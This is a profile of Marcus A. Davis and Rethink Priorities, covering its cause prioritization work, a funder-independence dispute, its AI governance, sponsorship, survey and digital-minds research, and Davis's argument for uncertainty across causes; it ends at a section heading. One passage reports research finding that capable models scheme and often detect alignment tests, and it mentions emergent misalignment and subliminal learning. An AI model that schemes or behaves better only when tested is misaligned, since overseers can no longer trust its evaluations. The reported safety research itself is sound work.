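# Marcus A. Davis on Rethink Priorities' AI research and on weighing AI risk against other causes

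## Who Marcus A. Davis is and why Rethink Priorities works on many causes

Marcus A. Davis is the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, a research organization that he and Peter Wildeford founded in 2018 to help donors, charities and policymakers decide where their money and effort do the most good. Both founders came from effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or time can help others most, and then try to act on what they find. The movement's members work on problems as different as malaria, factory farming and the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and they disagree about which deserves the most money and time.

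Effective altruists call a broad field of charitable work, such as global health or animal welfare, a cause area. Another cause area is reducing global catastrophic risks, which are threats that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilization, including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Cross-cause prioritization means comparing specific giving opportunities from different cause areas on one scale. This is difficult partly because the beneficiaries differ, so the comparison requires moral weights. A moral weight is how much a unit of one being's welfare counts relative to a unit of another's, for example a chicken's relative to a human's.

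The chances of success differ too, and people usually account for this with expected value, the sum of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant will certainly save 10 lives, while another of the same size has a 1 percent chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The second has an expected value of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, twice that of the first, but it has a 99 percent chance of saving nobody.

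Davis often reasons this way himself. In *Q&A with Marcus Davis*, a session at an online effective altruism conference in 2020, he put the chance that a snail is sentient at about 5 percent. He thought that was enough to make boiling snails alive irresponsible, since nobody would accept a 5 percent chance of setting a person on fire. He admitted that the analogy leaves out the complications of comparing species.

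### From local groups to Rethink Priorities

In *Marcus Davis*, a profile on an effective altruism website, Davis says he first read about GiveWell in Peter Singer's book *Practical Ethics*. GiveWell evaluates global health charities by how much they help per dollar. Davis began to volunteer. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for a podcast in 2022, lists Effective Altruism Chicago and the Local Effective Altruism Network among his early projects.

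In the summer of 2015 Davis interned at Charity Science, a small charity, not at all confident that it would become his career. The internship led to a job helping to start Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people launch new charities, and then to Charity Science Health, which he announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2016. Charity Science Health sent text messages reminding new parents in India to have their children vaccinated. There he analyzed interventions against global poverty and grew more interested in research. Before leaving, he made a spreadsheet of possible career paths, estimating what he would earn in each, how much good he would do and what an employer would do without him, and founding an organization looked like a good option.

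Looking back in June 2023, Wildeford and Davis said they had been convinced that the welfare of farmed and wild animals mattered a great deal, but had not known which ways of helping would work. They also had not known how to compare long-shot grants with the safer returns of GiveWell's top charities. They planned to apply the methods of global health research to neglected areas, including animal welfare and the risks of AI. They gave the project a six-month trial and committed to closing it within a year if it had no discernible effect.

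The first research was on vaccines. The estimated cost of developing and distributing a typical vaccine ranged nearly 400-fold, from $18 to $7,000 per DALY (disability-adjusted life year, roughly one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death), according to Rethink Priorities' staff page *Marcus A. Davis*, which summarizes the work. The research made its authors much warier of taking such estimates literally, and they warned that it is not enough to divide an estimate by ten and call the result conservative.

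Rethink Priorities grew from two staff at the start of 2018 to ten by mid-2020, and had 46 staff and 12 fellows by the time of the 80,000 Hours interview. In June 2023 Wildeford and Davis counted 70 core staff, 30 contractors, and 25 people at outside projects whose operations Rethink Priorities supported. Its mix of work also changed. In December 2019 it spent 80 percent of its time on animal welfare, and it didn't begin AI research until early 2022.

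By 2022 the founders were co-CEOs and had divided the organization between them. Davis oversaw animal welfare and global health, while Wildeford oversaw surveys and longtermism (work aimed at the far future, including AI). Davis told 80,000 Hours that the split was "one of convenience", because Wildeford had worked in machine learning, and did not reflect a strong ideological disagreement. In July 2024 Davis became sole CEO and Wildeford moved to AI projects within the organization. Rethink Priorities cited Wildeford's expertise and developments in AI among its reasons, and said it had more than 60 staff. Wildeford was responsible for the AI work for most of the period before July 2024, so that work is weak evidence of what Davis thought about AI.

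### The case for several causes

Davis gave his fullest brief explanation of this breadth when a forum reader asked why Rethink Priorities still put significant resources into global health when animal welfare looked more cost-effective. He replied that the areas differ in how much money they contain and how many people researchers can influence, that neither money nor talent moves freely between them, and that moral and decision-theoretic uncertainty remains. This uncertainty covers whose welfare counts and how much, and whether to act on expected value at all when the chance of success is small.

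He thought that global health has hundreds of millions more "plausibly influenceable dollars" than animal welfare, and that GiveWell alone was probably larger than all non-governmental spending on farmed animals worldwide. GiveWell is not going to shift its funds to animals, but it could spend them better in some cases. As an invented example, research that makes $300 million of health spending 2 percent more effective is worth as much as an extra $6 million for health. A dollar may well do more good for animals than for health, but health research can still be the better use of a researcher's year if it can influence enough money.

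Much the same is true of people. Most people who work in a field are not "cause neutral", as Davis put it, and would not switch to another field because of an argument. If Rethink Priorities let its global health researchers go, they would not become animal welfare researchers with comparable influence.

On uncertainty, Davis pointed to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 series on causes and uncertainty, the charity's value looked robustly positive under different theories of how to make decisions. None of the interventions against existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) did as well on this test, and neither did some of the animal interventions. Davis saw this as another reason to keep working on global health, but said he was still unsure how to make such trade-offs.

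All of this supports having somebody do research in each area, but it is a weaker argument for one organization doing all of it. In July 2023 a reader raised roughly that objection in *AMA Peter Wildeford co-CEO at Rethink Priorities*, telling Wildeford that the five focus areas "seem like they have little in common". Davis had partly conceded the point a year earlier, when he told 80,000 Hours that the animal and longtermist departments did not need to talk to each other that much from day to day, and that the organization hired most researchers into a particular cause. The departments do share an operations staff, a survey team, and lessons about hiring and management. They also share the Worldview Investigations Team, which studies moral weights, attitudes to risk, models for comparing causes, and digital minds (AI systems considered as possible bearers of consciousness or welfare). That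 team is probably the best reason for keeping the work in one organization, because it studies how to compare the causes.

Comparison was once less central. In their 2018 launch post, the founders said they preferred finding neglected opportunities to ranking known ones, and thought they were "unlikely to convince people of the number one cause". In a later fundraising post, Davis said the gap he and Wildeford had seen in 2018 was a shortage of "rigorous comparative analysis". The two accounts are compatible, despite the clear change in emphasis.

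Personal fit also mattered. When asked in 2020 why the organization studied nuclear weapons and not AI, Davis said that he and Wildeford were drawn to quantitative work, which suited the nuclear field. Two years later he said that spending on longtermist causes had grown to hundreds of millions of dollars, so it was important to answer the basic questions there. His argument about influenceable money, which he made when discussing bed nets and chickens, therefore applies to AI too.

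### Strategy and mistakes

In the 2020 session, Davis described a survey of about 100 people the organization most wanted to reach. Many had read a good deal of its research, but few had changed careers, or started or stopped a project, because of it. The organization also had not yet found what he most wanted, a new charity that could absorb $2 million a year. In *Ask Rethink Priorities Anything (AMA)*, Davis (2020) said its biggest mistake so far was not doing enough, early enough, to work out how its research would have an effect and to talk with the funders and charities who might use it.

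By 2022, Davis divided research into three kinds. Foundational research starts from a sense that a question matters, with no particular user in mind. Rethink Priorities had begun with this kind of work in 2018 but now did little of it. Consultancy answers a paying client's question. Think-tank research isn't commissioned, but it has a definite plan for changing someone's decisions; his example was the early work on moral weight. Consultancy had grown quickly. Its value was obvious because the client was often about to spend millions, but less of the work was made public. Of about a dozen global health reports, mostly written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), perhaps three were public at the time.

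Davis told 80,000 Hours that he should have hired professional operations staff much sooner. He was still doing the budgets himself when Rethink Priorities had seven or eight staff, and he thought his own attention had become one of the main limits on growth.

He also said in 2020 that he wanted more varied funders. The organization raised about $10.7 million in 2022, 40 percent of it from Open Philanthropy.

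### The dispute over funders' influence

In late 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) published a fundraising appeal in which Wildeford wrote about fighting to keep the organization "intellectually independent". A reader asked for proof. In the exchange that followed, *Can you assure me that Rethink's researchers are independent?*, Wildeford said that no client could veto publication and that he knew of no case where a client had objected to something the organization wanted to publish. He also said that the largest client supplied about 47 percent of that year's income.

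Saulius Šimčikas, who had worked there for four years, then wrote that Open Philanthropy had once asked for his opinion of a grant for research on wild animal welfare. He recommended the grant, but added in the same email that effective altruists should not fund many such researchers, because he did not find the area very promising. He said that when the organization asked him to resign, it cited that sentence as one of the reasons, since Open Philanthropy was a main funder of its wild animal work. "That did not make me feel very independent", he wrote, though he said it was perhaps the only such instance in his time there. He worried that the organization's research on priorities might soften conclusions that threatened its income.

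Šimčikas later qualified this account, saying that he had already said he would leave in three months, that the email was not the main reason he left sooner, and that the decision made sense to him.

Davis apologized for how Šimčikas had felt and said that neither the email nor the disagreement about wild animals was the reason for the resignation. He wrote that leadership had refused to publish Šimčikas's articles on the subject under the organization's name because it found the reasoning unconvincing, and that Open Philanthropy played no part in that decision. He added that he had personally encouraged Šimčikas to publish them independently. Šimčikas largely confirmed this. He remembered a somewhat different objection, that the articles were opinion pieces and not academic enough, but he also said that Davis had given detailed feedback and offered him paid time to finish them.

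Davis did defend a rule that if researchers are about to tell a funder something implying it should seriously cut its support for a department, they should tell management beforehand, including roughly what they plan to say. But he said that when Rethink Priorities compares causes, "funders don't filter or factor into our views in any way."

He backed this with figures in a separate comment. The organization was on track to spend about $900,000 on the Worldview Investigations Team in 2023, including about $210,000 from Open Philanthropy. Of that grant money, $152,000 paid for work on the foundation's internal priorities. The remaining $58,000 went to public work and made up about 8 percent of the roughly $750,000 spent on it. The foundation's share of funding for moral weight research was larger, at a little over a third. It provided $330,000 between 2021 and 2023, while about $603,000 came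 from individual donors and unrestricted funds.

These numbers are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not commission the public comparisons of causes. They are weaker evidence against pressure from the funder, because a funder that supplies a large part of an organization's whole budget matters to every team in it. Davis had said in 2020 that fundraising was one factor in how the organization divided its time between causes, and that money earmarked for a cause tends in the long run to raise spending on it by about the same amount. By his own account, then, donors affect which questions his staff study, though he denied in 2023 that they affect the answers.

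Šimčikas objected that the rule restricted doubts but not enthusiasm. If he had been enthusiastic about wild animal research, he could have told the funder without asking anyone. Doubts had to go through his manager to the directors, and a busy researcher might not reply to the funder at all. He also asked whether a researcher on priorities who concluded that AI safety mattered more than every other cause could say so freely to funders of the other departments. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, who sometimes acts as a funder himself, called the policy "a very substantial tax on sharing information with funders". Wildeford replied that an organization of about 70 people needs rules that would make no sense for one of seven. Size does explain why managers want to avoid surprises and why they fear that a funder will mistake one researcher's view for the organization's. But the rule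 still treats doubts and enthusiasm differently, and a funder who knows about it has reason to read less into a researcher's silence.

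## The AI work Rethink Priorities has done under Davis

Rethink Priorities took up AI research four years after its founding, and AI soon became the most expensive part of its plans. In mid-2023 the organization asked donors for $15.1 million to fund its work through the end of 2024, a little more than the roughly $14 million it had spent in its entire history. The largest item was AI governance, at $3.9 million. Another $2.5 million was for an existential security team, which tried to launch new projects to reduce existential risk and was focusing on AI safety at the time. Together the two teams made up 42 percent of the request.

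The November 2025 request was very different. In *Rethink Priorities*, that year's annual review and funding appeal, Davis, Kieran Greig and colleagues (2025) put the core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million assuming no growth, and said the organization could productively use at least $9.3 million. AI strategy accounted for $525,000 of the larger sum, less than 6 percent.

| Area | Sought in mid-2023, through 2024 | Sought in November 2025, through 2026 |
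| --- | --- | --- |
| AI governance (2023) or AI strategy (2025) | $3.9 million | $0.525 million |
| Existential security | $2.5 million | no such team |
| Animal welfare | $3.5 million | $2.185 million |
| Global health and development | $2.6 million | $1.785 million |
| Surveys and data analysis | $1.5 million | $0.305 million |
| Worldview investigations | $1.1 million | $2.0 million |
| Core operations | no separate line | $2.5 million |
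| Total | $15.1 million | $9.3 million |

The table exaggerates the retreat from AI. The later figures exclude the old governance team, which had become its own institute and was preparing to leave. They also exclude the AI safety groups that Rethink Priorities administers for a fee.

Meanwhile, AI had become a subject for nearly every department. The global health team put it first on its list of topics for independent research. The animal welfare team was examining AI's effect on fish farming and wanted $30,000 to study whether AI would help meat substitutes compete with meat. The Worldview Investigations Team wanted to expand its research on digital minds, although $825,000 of its $2 million request was for comparing causes. In August 2026, Rethink Priorities also advertised in Dane Valerie's *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) for an "AI Integration Lead" to find out where AI could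 reliably help with its research and operations.

### From a governance team to a separate institute

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. The original team worked under Wildeford, and by 2023 it focused on four subjects: the specialized chips that advanced AI needs, China, the practices of AI companies, and American regulation. Among other things, it asked how the 2022 US export controls on semiconductors were working and how the government should change them. The team reported more demand from decision-makers than its staff could meet.

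Rethink Priorities turned this team into the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes the institute's mission as reducing risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. IAPS would do long research projects, give officials quick briefings, and help people enter the field.

At first the institute had a new name but was not legally independent. IAPS names Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor on an undated governance page, meaning the older charity gives it a legal home and administrative support. IAPS also says it answers to Rethink Priorities' board. Wildeford stayed on as its chief advisory executive after stepping down as co-CEO, and by the end of 2025 Jenny Marron was its executive director.

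Much of IAPS's money came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs in January 2024 and added $828,049 that April. The two grants total about $3.7 million, close to what Rethink Priorities had sought for AI governance the year before. IAPS refuses money from for-profit organizations, so the AI companies it studies cannot fund it. This policy does not address dependence on a single large foundation, which was the worry in the 2023 dispute over Rethink Priorities' own independence.

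The institute has stayed close to the team's original subjects. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* highlights a memo on closing gaps in the chip export controls and another on priorities for frontier AI policy. It also recommends a strategy for directing some AI-automated research toward security. *IAPS 2025 Year in Review* (Marron, 2025) lists work on AI agents, cybersecurity and chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer. These lists show that IAPS is productive, but not whether any official acted differently because of its work, which is the kind of effect Davis had looked for in Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of its readers.

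Davis and colleagues wrote that IAPS would become a fully separate entity in 2026, but they gave no month and no terms for dividing staff and money. When a reader asked why the team was leaving, Davis replied that both sides "thought they could be more impactful" apart. He mentioned a variety of reasons but named only one, that the two had different operational needs. Sharing operations staff is one of the main practical benefits of keeping several causes in one organization, but IAPS apparently no longer benefited much from it. Davis and colleagues also listed the separation among the things that had put extra demands on operations in 2025.

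The same reader asked why Rethink Priorities was starting another AI team so soon after the first one left. Davis answered that plenty of AI work remains outside the "DC-centered AI policy" that IAPS mainly does. He thought Rethink Priorities might have an advantage in helping new groups start and in exploring new research questions about navigating transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as an industrial revolution would.

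The AI Strategy team was new and barely existed when he wrote this, with estimated spending of $25,000 for 2025. Davis and colleagues wanted $270,000 to employ two researchers for a year, or $525,000 to employ four. They planned to survey the field for gaps and to answer questions such as which AI tools for reducing risk most deserve further work, and what kinds of safety tests the field needs. The team might also help found organizations to monitor risks or to pass safety information between AI companies. Rethink Priorities' *AI Strategy Team Lead*, a job advertisement with a 2026 closing date, lists a salary of $120,000 to $200,000, the top of which is almost three quarters of the smaller budget. The person hired would set the team's direction and build it.

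The plan resembles the existential security team of 2023 at least as much as the governance team, since the plan and the existential security team were both meant to find ideas for new projects and help people launch them. Davis is more directly responsible for the plan than for the earlier AI work, because the organization made it after he became sole CEO. It is therefore better evidence of what he wants from AI research, although its budget is only a modest commitment.

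### Running the back office for AI safety groups

People who want to start an AI safety project need contracts, payroll and often visas before they can do much research, and many funders can give only to a registered charity. Under fiscal sponsorship, Rethink Priorities receives the funder's money for the project and handles its hiring and accounts. The project pays a fee, and its own leaders run the research.

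Rethink Priorities launched this service, called Special Projects, in 2022. Early users included Epoch, which forecasts the development of AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In 2025 the program had eight sponsored projects, one client on a service contract, and the equivalent of four full-time staff. It helped bring in 22 employees and 10 contractors, obtained six visas, and received 40 expressions of interest from groups seeking sponsorship.

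Davis and colleagues forecast that the projects would spend $7,695,887 that year. They expected Rethink Priorities' research departments and core operations, excluding IAPS and the fundraising team, to spend $5.75 million. The organization thus expected to handle more money for other people's projects than it spent on most of its own work. Supporting the projects cost about $650,000, or roughly 8 cents per dollar of project spending. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025), a shorter version for donors, lists IAPS among the nine initiatives the organization had supported, so the project total may include IAPS's spending.

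Apollo Research is one of two groups behind the best-known results. It studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues a goal while hiding it from the people overseeing it. In 2025 it published results from a collaboration with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, and from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It found that more capable models are better at scheming, and that models, especially Claude Sonnet 3.7, often detect when someone is testing their alignment. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, which would make the test less reliable.

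Truthful AI, directed by Owain Evans, works on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. The group also contributed to a study of subliminal learning, in which language models picked up traits from text that another model generated and that had no apparent connection with those traits.

Other sponsored groups mostly train people or build tools:

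- The Vista Institute for AI Policy ran two online courses on AI and law, with 85 participants in total.
- The Global Challenges Project held four workshops on risks from AI and biology for more than 120 students.
- The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute released Squiggle AI, which helps users build probabilistic models, including rough cost-effectiveness estimates.
- The newly launched Centre for AI Security and Access works on spreading access to AI around the world without weakening security.

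Credit for the research belongs to these groups, and Rethink Priorities can claim only what would have gone worse without its help. Truthful AI moved to Rethink Priorities from another sponsor, and Evans thought the group would otherwise have lost considerable time setting up its own structure or looking for a different sponsor, which it might not have found. He also credited the program with letting the group hire quickly and with maintaining his visa. Rethink Priorities printed his words in a fundraising appeal, so it probably chose favorable ones, but his claim is modest and easy to believe. Davis and colleagues said they were developing a system to track the later effects of the organization's work and planned to present results in 2026.

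Sponsorship is probably the organization's largest contribution to AI safety under Davis, measured by spending, but it is poor evidence of how he ranks AI against other causes. Fees cover the cost, so Rethink Priorities can host as many AI groups as its administrators can manage without taking money from research on malaria or chickens. For 2026, it planned to take on more projects, mainly ones that reduce risks from AI.

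### Polling people about AI

The survey team serves organizations in every cause area, and most of its results go privately to the clients who commissioned them. For a public project in 2023, it surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about AI to repeat and extend other recent polls. Repeating polls is useful here because small changes in wording can change answers considerably when people have not thought much about a subject.

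The American respondents were cautious about AI and favored federal regulation, even though they thought other dangers, such as nuclear war, were more likely to cause human extinction. Both results are relevant to anyone campaigning for AI regulation.

By 2025 the team's research had shifted toward how people use AI. With support from Open Philanthropy, the team ran a series of surveys and expert interviews on the changing use of large language models and their effects, covering the general public, workers in relevant industries, and power users. It also ran a replication study on public and expert forecasts of AI risks with academics from effective altruism.

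For 2026 the team wanted $50,000 to $200,000 to study digital minds. It proposed to find out what different audiences understand by the term, how likely they think digital consciousness is, and how best to talk to them about it. Davis and colleagues said the projects would help "promote and guide this nascent field". Those aims can conflict, because promoting the field involves looking for wording that will impress the public, while guiding it requires being willing to find that the public is right to be unimpressed. The proposal would be stronger if the team separated the two aims.

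### Digital minds and AI's attitudes to risk

There is no agreed test for whether an AI system is conscious, because theories of consciousness differ on what counts as evidence. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of a piece of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialized processes at once. Software could in principle do this. Other theories tie consciousness to a living body, so under those theories fluent conversation is not evidence of it. If a chatbot is assessed using just one theory, the answer depends heavily on which theory is chosen.

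The Worldview Investigations Team built its Digital Consciousness Model to deal with this problem. The model assesses an AI system for traits of consciousness under a wide range of theories in one framework. In general, the simplest way to combine rival theories is a weighted average. As an invented example, suppose someone finds two theories equally plausible and thinks a system has a 20 percent chance of being conscious if the first is true and no chance if the second is. The combined probability is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percent. Another person could agree with both estimates but reach 2 percent by giving the first theory a weight of only 0.1. This calculation cannot settle which theory is right, but it helps people see whether they disagree about the system itself or about which theory of consciousness is more plausible.

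Davis and colleagues described the model as an early framework. Their review contained no verdict on any language model, and they planned to publish the model in early 2026. Before that, Jeff Sebo of New York University convened a workshop where people from major AI companies, universities and research nonprofits discussed it.

The team also produced what Davis and colleagues called the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. They wanted to judge how large this new cause area might be, which depends as much on the number of systems as on the probability that each is conscious. If there were a billion copies of a system with a 1 percent chance of being conscious, the expected number of conscious systems would be 10 million. But copies of the same system are probably either all conscious or all not, so the realistic outcomes are a billion conscious systems or,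 far more likely, none. A donor who dislikes long shots may refuse to treat that as equivalent to 10 million systems that are certain to be conscious.

In the opening letter of the 2025 review, which he signed alone, Davis explained why his organization works on such a speculative subject. He wrote that when it identifies areas like digital consciousness or invertebrate welfare "before they're crowded", it can influence them while they are still taking shape. He had already acknowledged a drawback in an early reply to a reader about research on very large questions, such as moral weight and invertebrate sentience. The results could have huge effects if they changed people's beliefs, he said, but could be fairly unlikely to change them. Funding reflects this uncertainty. The early work on digital consciousness depended on unrestricted donations, which the organization's main institutional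 funders typically do not give.

The AI Cognition Initiative, planned for 2026, continues the digital minds research and adds a technical project on AI systems' attitudes to risk. For example, a cautious chooser may prefer a certain $50 to a 50 percent chance of $110, even though the gamble has a higher expected value of $55. The researchers want to measure how cautious AI systems are, test whether their choices change with the setting, such as when they deal with other, risk-seeking AI agents, and examine ways of adjusting their attitudes to risk. The subject suits this team, which already studies how much risk human donors should accept. The work also has practical uses whether or not any AI system is conscious, because people increasingly let AI systems make decisions for them.

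The initiative also covers policy. Davis and colleagues sought $130,000 to study whether conscious AI systems would warrant individual rights like those of humans, welfare protections like those of animals, or a new legal framework. In a job advertisement with a June 2026 deadline, *Researcher, AI Cognition Initiative (Economics Focus)*, Rethink Priorities sought someone to study how technical advances in AI will interact with markets. It said the public research should "anchor policy conversations currently happening almost entirely within industry."

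## Davis's argument that no cause can confidently be called the best

Rethink Priorities had worked on several causes for years before its chief executive published a full philosophical argument against calling any one of them the best. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, published in July, Davis (2025) argued that nobody has strong enough grounds to be highly confident that any one intervention, or class of interventions, is the best. He applied this to all three of the movement's main causes: preventing global catastrophes, preventing animal suffering, and helping people in extreme poverty.

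Davis concluded that no cause can confidently be called the best. He did not say that the causes are equally good or that there is no best one. He said he was in no position to tell any particular donor what to do. He took the argument as a reason to spread money across causes, but did not defend that step at length.

Davis's argument has four premises. First, comparisons between causes depend on philosophical judgments. Second, the evidence for those judgments is weak. Third, the rules for combining uncertain ethical views give conflicting answers even when applied to the same beliefs. Fourth, the evidence for any one of these rules is weaker than the evidence from a single randomized trial, which effective altruists already distrust.

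### Why the philosophical evidence is weak

Almost any ethical theory implies that saving 100 lives is better than saving 10, other things being equal. But to choose between malaria nets and pandemic prevention, a donor has to answer questions that no trial of bed nets can settle: which ethical theory to use, how to act on small probabilities, and how much future people count. Including chickens in the comparison raises another such question, which is how much moral weight they have relative to humans.

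Philosophers mostly test their answers with thought experiments. Davis's clearest example comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who in a 2013 thesis tested five views about the value of creating additional people against twelve cases. Even the best-performing view had a clear problem in one case and an unclear result in two, while the worst had clear problems in eight. Beckstead counted this in favor of the best performer. Davis praised him for presenting the results so openly, but pointed out that someone still has to decide how bad each problem is.

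People differ a great deal on how to compare populations. Views like the one Beckstead favors lead to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people living very well. Parfit pictured those lives as Muzak and potatoes, and thought no quantity of them could outweigh the best things in life. Davis remarked that he had never found Muzak or potatoes that bad. In *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*, a shorter version for his newsletter, he wrote that people probably shouldn't be 75 percent confident of either answer to questions like this one, let alone 90 percent.

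He also drew an analogy with a hypothetical dispute among biologists over ten rival theories of the origin of life. The biologists have disagreed for decades about which theory is right, which methods to use, and what each method shows. Decisive evidence will probably never arrive, and each biologist has social and financial reasons to keep promoting the theory he or she started with. Davis thought an outsider's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the best theory should probably not be much above 0.1, and definitely not above 0.5. He thought an expert could hardly justify much more than 0.2, even if many experts professed 0.75 or higher. In a footnote he added that 0.1 may be far too high if the next century is likely to produce twenty or thirty new theories.

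These figures depend on how one counts. In *What beats intuition when it comes to doing good?*, a March 2026 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Davis guessed that philosophers divide about equally among virtue ethics (which starts from good character), deontology (which starts from duties) and consequentialism (which judges actions by their results). Someone who counts three families of theory rather than ten variants will start near a third for each.

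A donor can have low confidence in every theory and still be confident about what to do. If nine of the ten theories favored the same grant, a donor could give each theory a credence of 0.1 and be 90 percent confident in the grant. So the argument also requires that plausible theories recommend different spending, and that there is no agreed rule for resolving the disagreement.

### The same beliefs, different budgets

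Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right, rather than about facts. An aggregation method is a rule for turning partial belief in several theories into one decision.

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. A donor has 60 percent confidence in one theory, under which a health grant is worth 10 points and an animal grant 8. The donor has 40 percent confidence in a second theory, under which the health grant is worth nothing and the animal grant 10 points.

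| Aggregation method | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the theory with the most credence | 60 percent against 40 | All to health |
| Split the budget by credence | 60 percent and 40 percent | 60 percent to health, 40 percent to animals |
| Take the weighted average | Health: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Animals: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8 | All to animals |

Davis looked for the same effect with his organization's moral parliament tool, which treats ethical theories as parties with seats in proportion to the user's credence in them. He entered nine invented projects, three each for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. In one set of runs, he gave every theory equal credence. In others, he left out Nietzscheanism, kept only the consequentialist theories, or gave popular theories unequal shares. With the same ethical and factual inputs, the choice of aggregation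 method could direct at least 75 percent of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to any of the three causes.

He then added a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. With only consequentialist theories in the parliament, the addition changed the budget substantially under the Borda method and slightly under the others. Borda is a voting rule that gives an option no points for ranking last, one point for ranking next to last, and so on.

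Under Borda, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins, as the donor in the table illustrates. With two grants, health scores 0.6 and animals 0.4, so health wins. The donor then considers a pest project, which ranks last under the first theory and between animals and health under the second. Health now scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, animals score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, and the pest project scores 0.4. Animals win, although the donor's view of health and animals has not changed.

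That is a well-known defect of Borda, so the result with the tenth project is better evidence against Borda than against confidence in general. The wide spread across methods matters more, and it supports Davis to the extent that those methods all deserve serious consideration. The spread also depends on the tool's factual estimates, and Davis accepted that sufficiently strong beliefs about facts could still make one cause win. For example, someone certain that all life will end next year whatever anyone does should value work on catastrophic risks very differently.

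He also concluded from the exercise that a little risk aversion, meaning extra weight on bad outcomes or on the chance of making no difference, tends to move money toward global health and animals. He further concluded that someone unsure about both the theories and the methods would probably not strongly favor any of the three causes. This second conclusion is plausible, but averaging over the methods is itself an aggregation method, and a donor could reasonably ask why they should use that one.

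### One randomized trial

Philosophers have had little time to sort out the methods. Davis dates the first definitive treatment to a book by Ted Lockhart in about 2000, followed by William MacAskill's longer study in 2014. Davis compares anyone who now claims firm answers about causes to William Godwin and his friends deciding in the early 1800s that they had solved utilitarianism and could design a government around it.

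In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets a treatment, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Effective altruists still hesitate to rely on one trial, because later studies often complicate the first result. Davis thinks even a compelling argument for an aggregation method is substantially weaker evidence than one such trial. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he said a single trial is "way stronger evidence than in most areas of philosophy" and called aggregation across moral views an "infant field".

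Comparing a contested argument to an unconfirmed trial works well as a demand for consistency, since someone who would not base a public policy on one such trial should hesitate to base a whole giving strategy on one such argument. The comparison is much less precise as a measure of how much confidence to have in the argument. Davis has informally asked effective altruists how confident they would be that a published trial with a large effect had at least got the direction of the effect right, and their answers ranged from 10 to 70 percent. He considered those answers practically worthless as evidence of what a proper survey would find.

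Davis's own argument is philosophical, so it might seem to undermine itself. He replied that he objects to high confidence, not to all philosophical argument, and that the problem is worst for questions that few people have worked on, and only for a short time. This is consistent if he holds his own conclusion with moderate confidence. He does so with aggregation methods, saying in 2026 that he was "pretty sympathetic" to splitting a budget in proportion to credence but not certain that it was right.

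### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and Toby Ord defended a different method in 2018, and it is prominent among effective altruists. They call it maximizing expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports it. For each action, the donor multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory, adds the products, and picks the action with the highest total. With two theories the formula is

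expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × C₁ + p₂ × C₂

where p is the credence in a theory and C the action's choiceworthiness under it. The weighted average in the table is a calculation of this kind.

The sum makes sense only if a point under one theory is worth the same as a point under another. Davis illustrated what can go wrong using a problem he credits to the philosopher Calvin Baker. Suppose a donor has 10 percent credence in contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it. Under an amplified version of the theory, the recommendations are the same but everything matters 100,000 times as much. The donor finds this version far-fetched and gives it 0.1 percent credence. If the stakes under ordinary contractualism are 1, that theory contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the total. The amplified version contributes 0.001 × 100,000 = 100, a thousand times as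 much.

Both versions recommend the same actions, so the problem arises only when the donor weighs contractualism against another theory. If the donor also has 50 percent credence in utilitarianism with stakes of 1, utilitarianism contributes only 0.5 and contractualism outweighs it by about 200 to 1. A utilitarian could respond by inventing an amplified utilitarianism. The decision would then depend on the donor's credences in theories that hardly anyone holds.

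A 2020 proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord avoids the problem in this example. Donors would rescale the theories so that their scores have equal variance, a measure of spread. Multiplying every score by 100,000 also increases their spread, so the rescaling cancels the multiplier and makes the two versions of contractualism identical. But it also means that nothing can matter more overall under one theory than under another. Davis raised a different objection, that the proposal does not specify how to treat extreme scores. A donor could drop them, shrink them or give them extra weight, and each choice might change the answer.

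Other methods have similar gaps. When his staff modeled approval voting, in which each theory accepts or rejects a proposed budget, they had to decide how close the budget must be to a theory's ideal to count as acceptable, and Davis saw no natural threshold. Under bargaining methods, someone has to decide whether to treat a theory that demands the whole budget as a coalition partner driving a hard bargain or as a terrorist whom no parliament would seat.

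Davis said in a footnote that he likes expected choiceworthiness on the whole. He criticized it at such length because his readers favor it.

### Fanaticism and the near-even gamble

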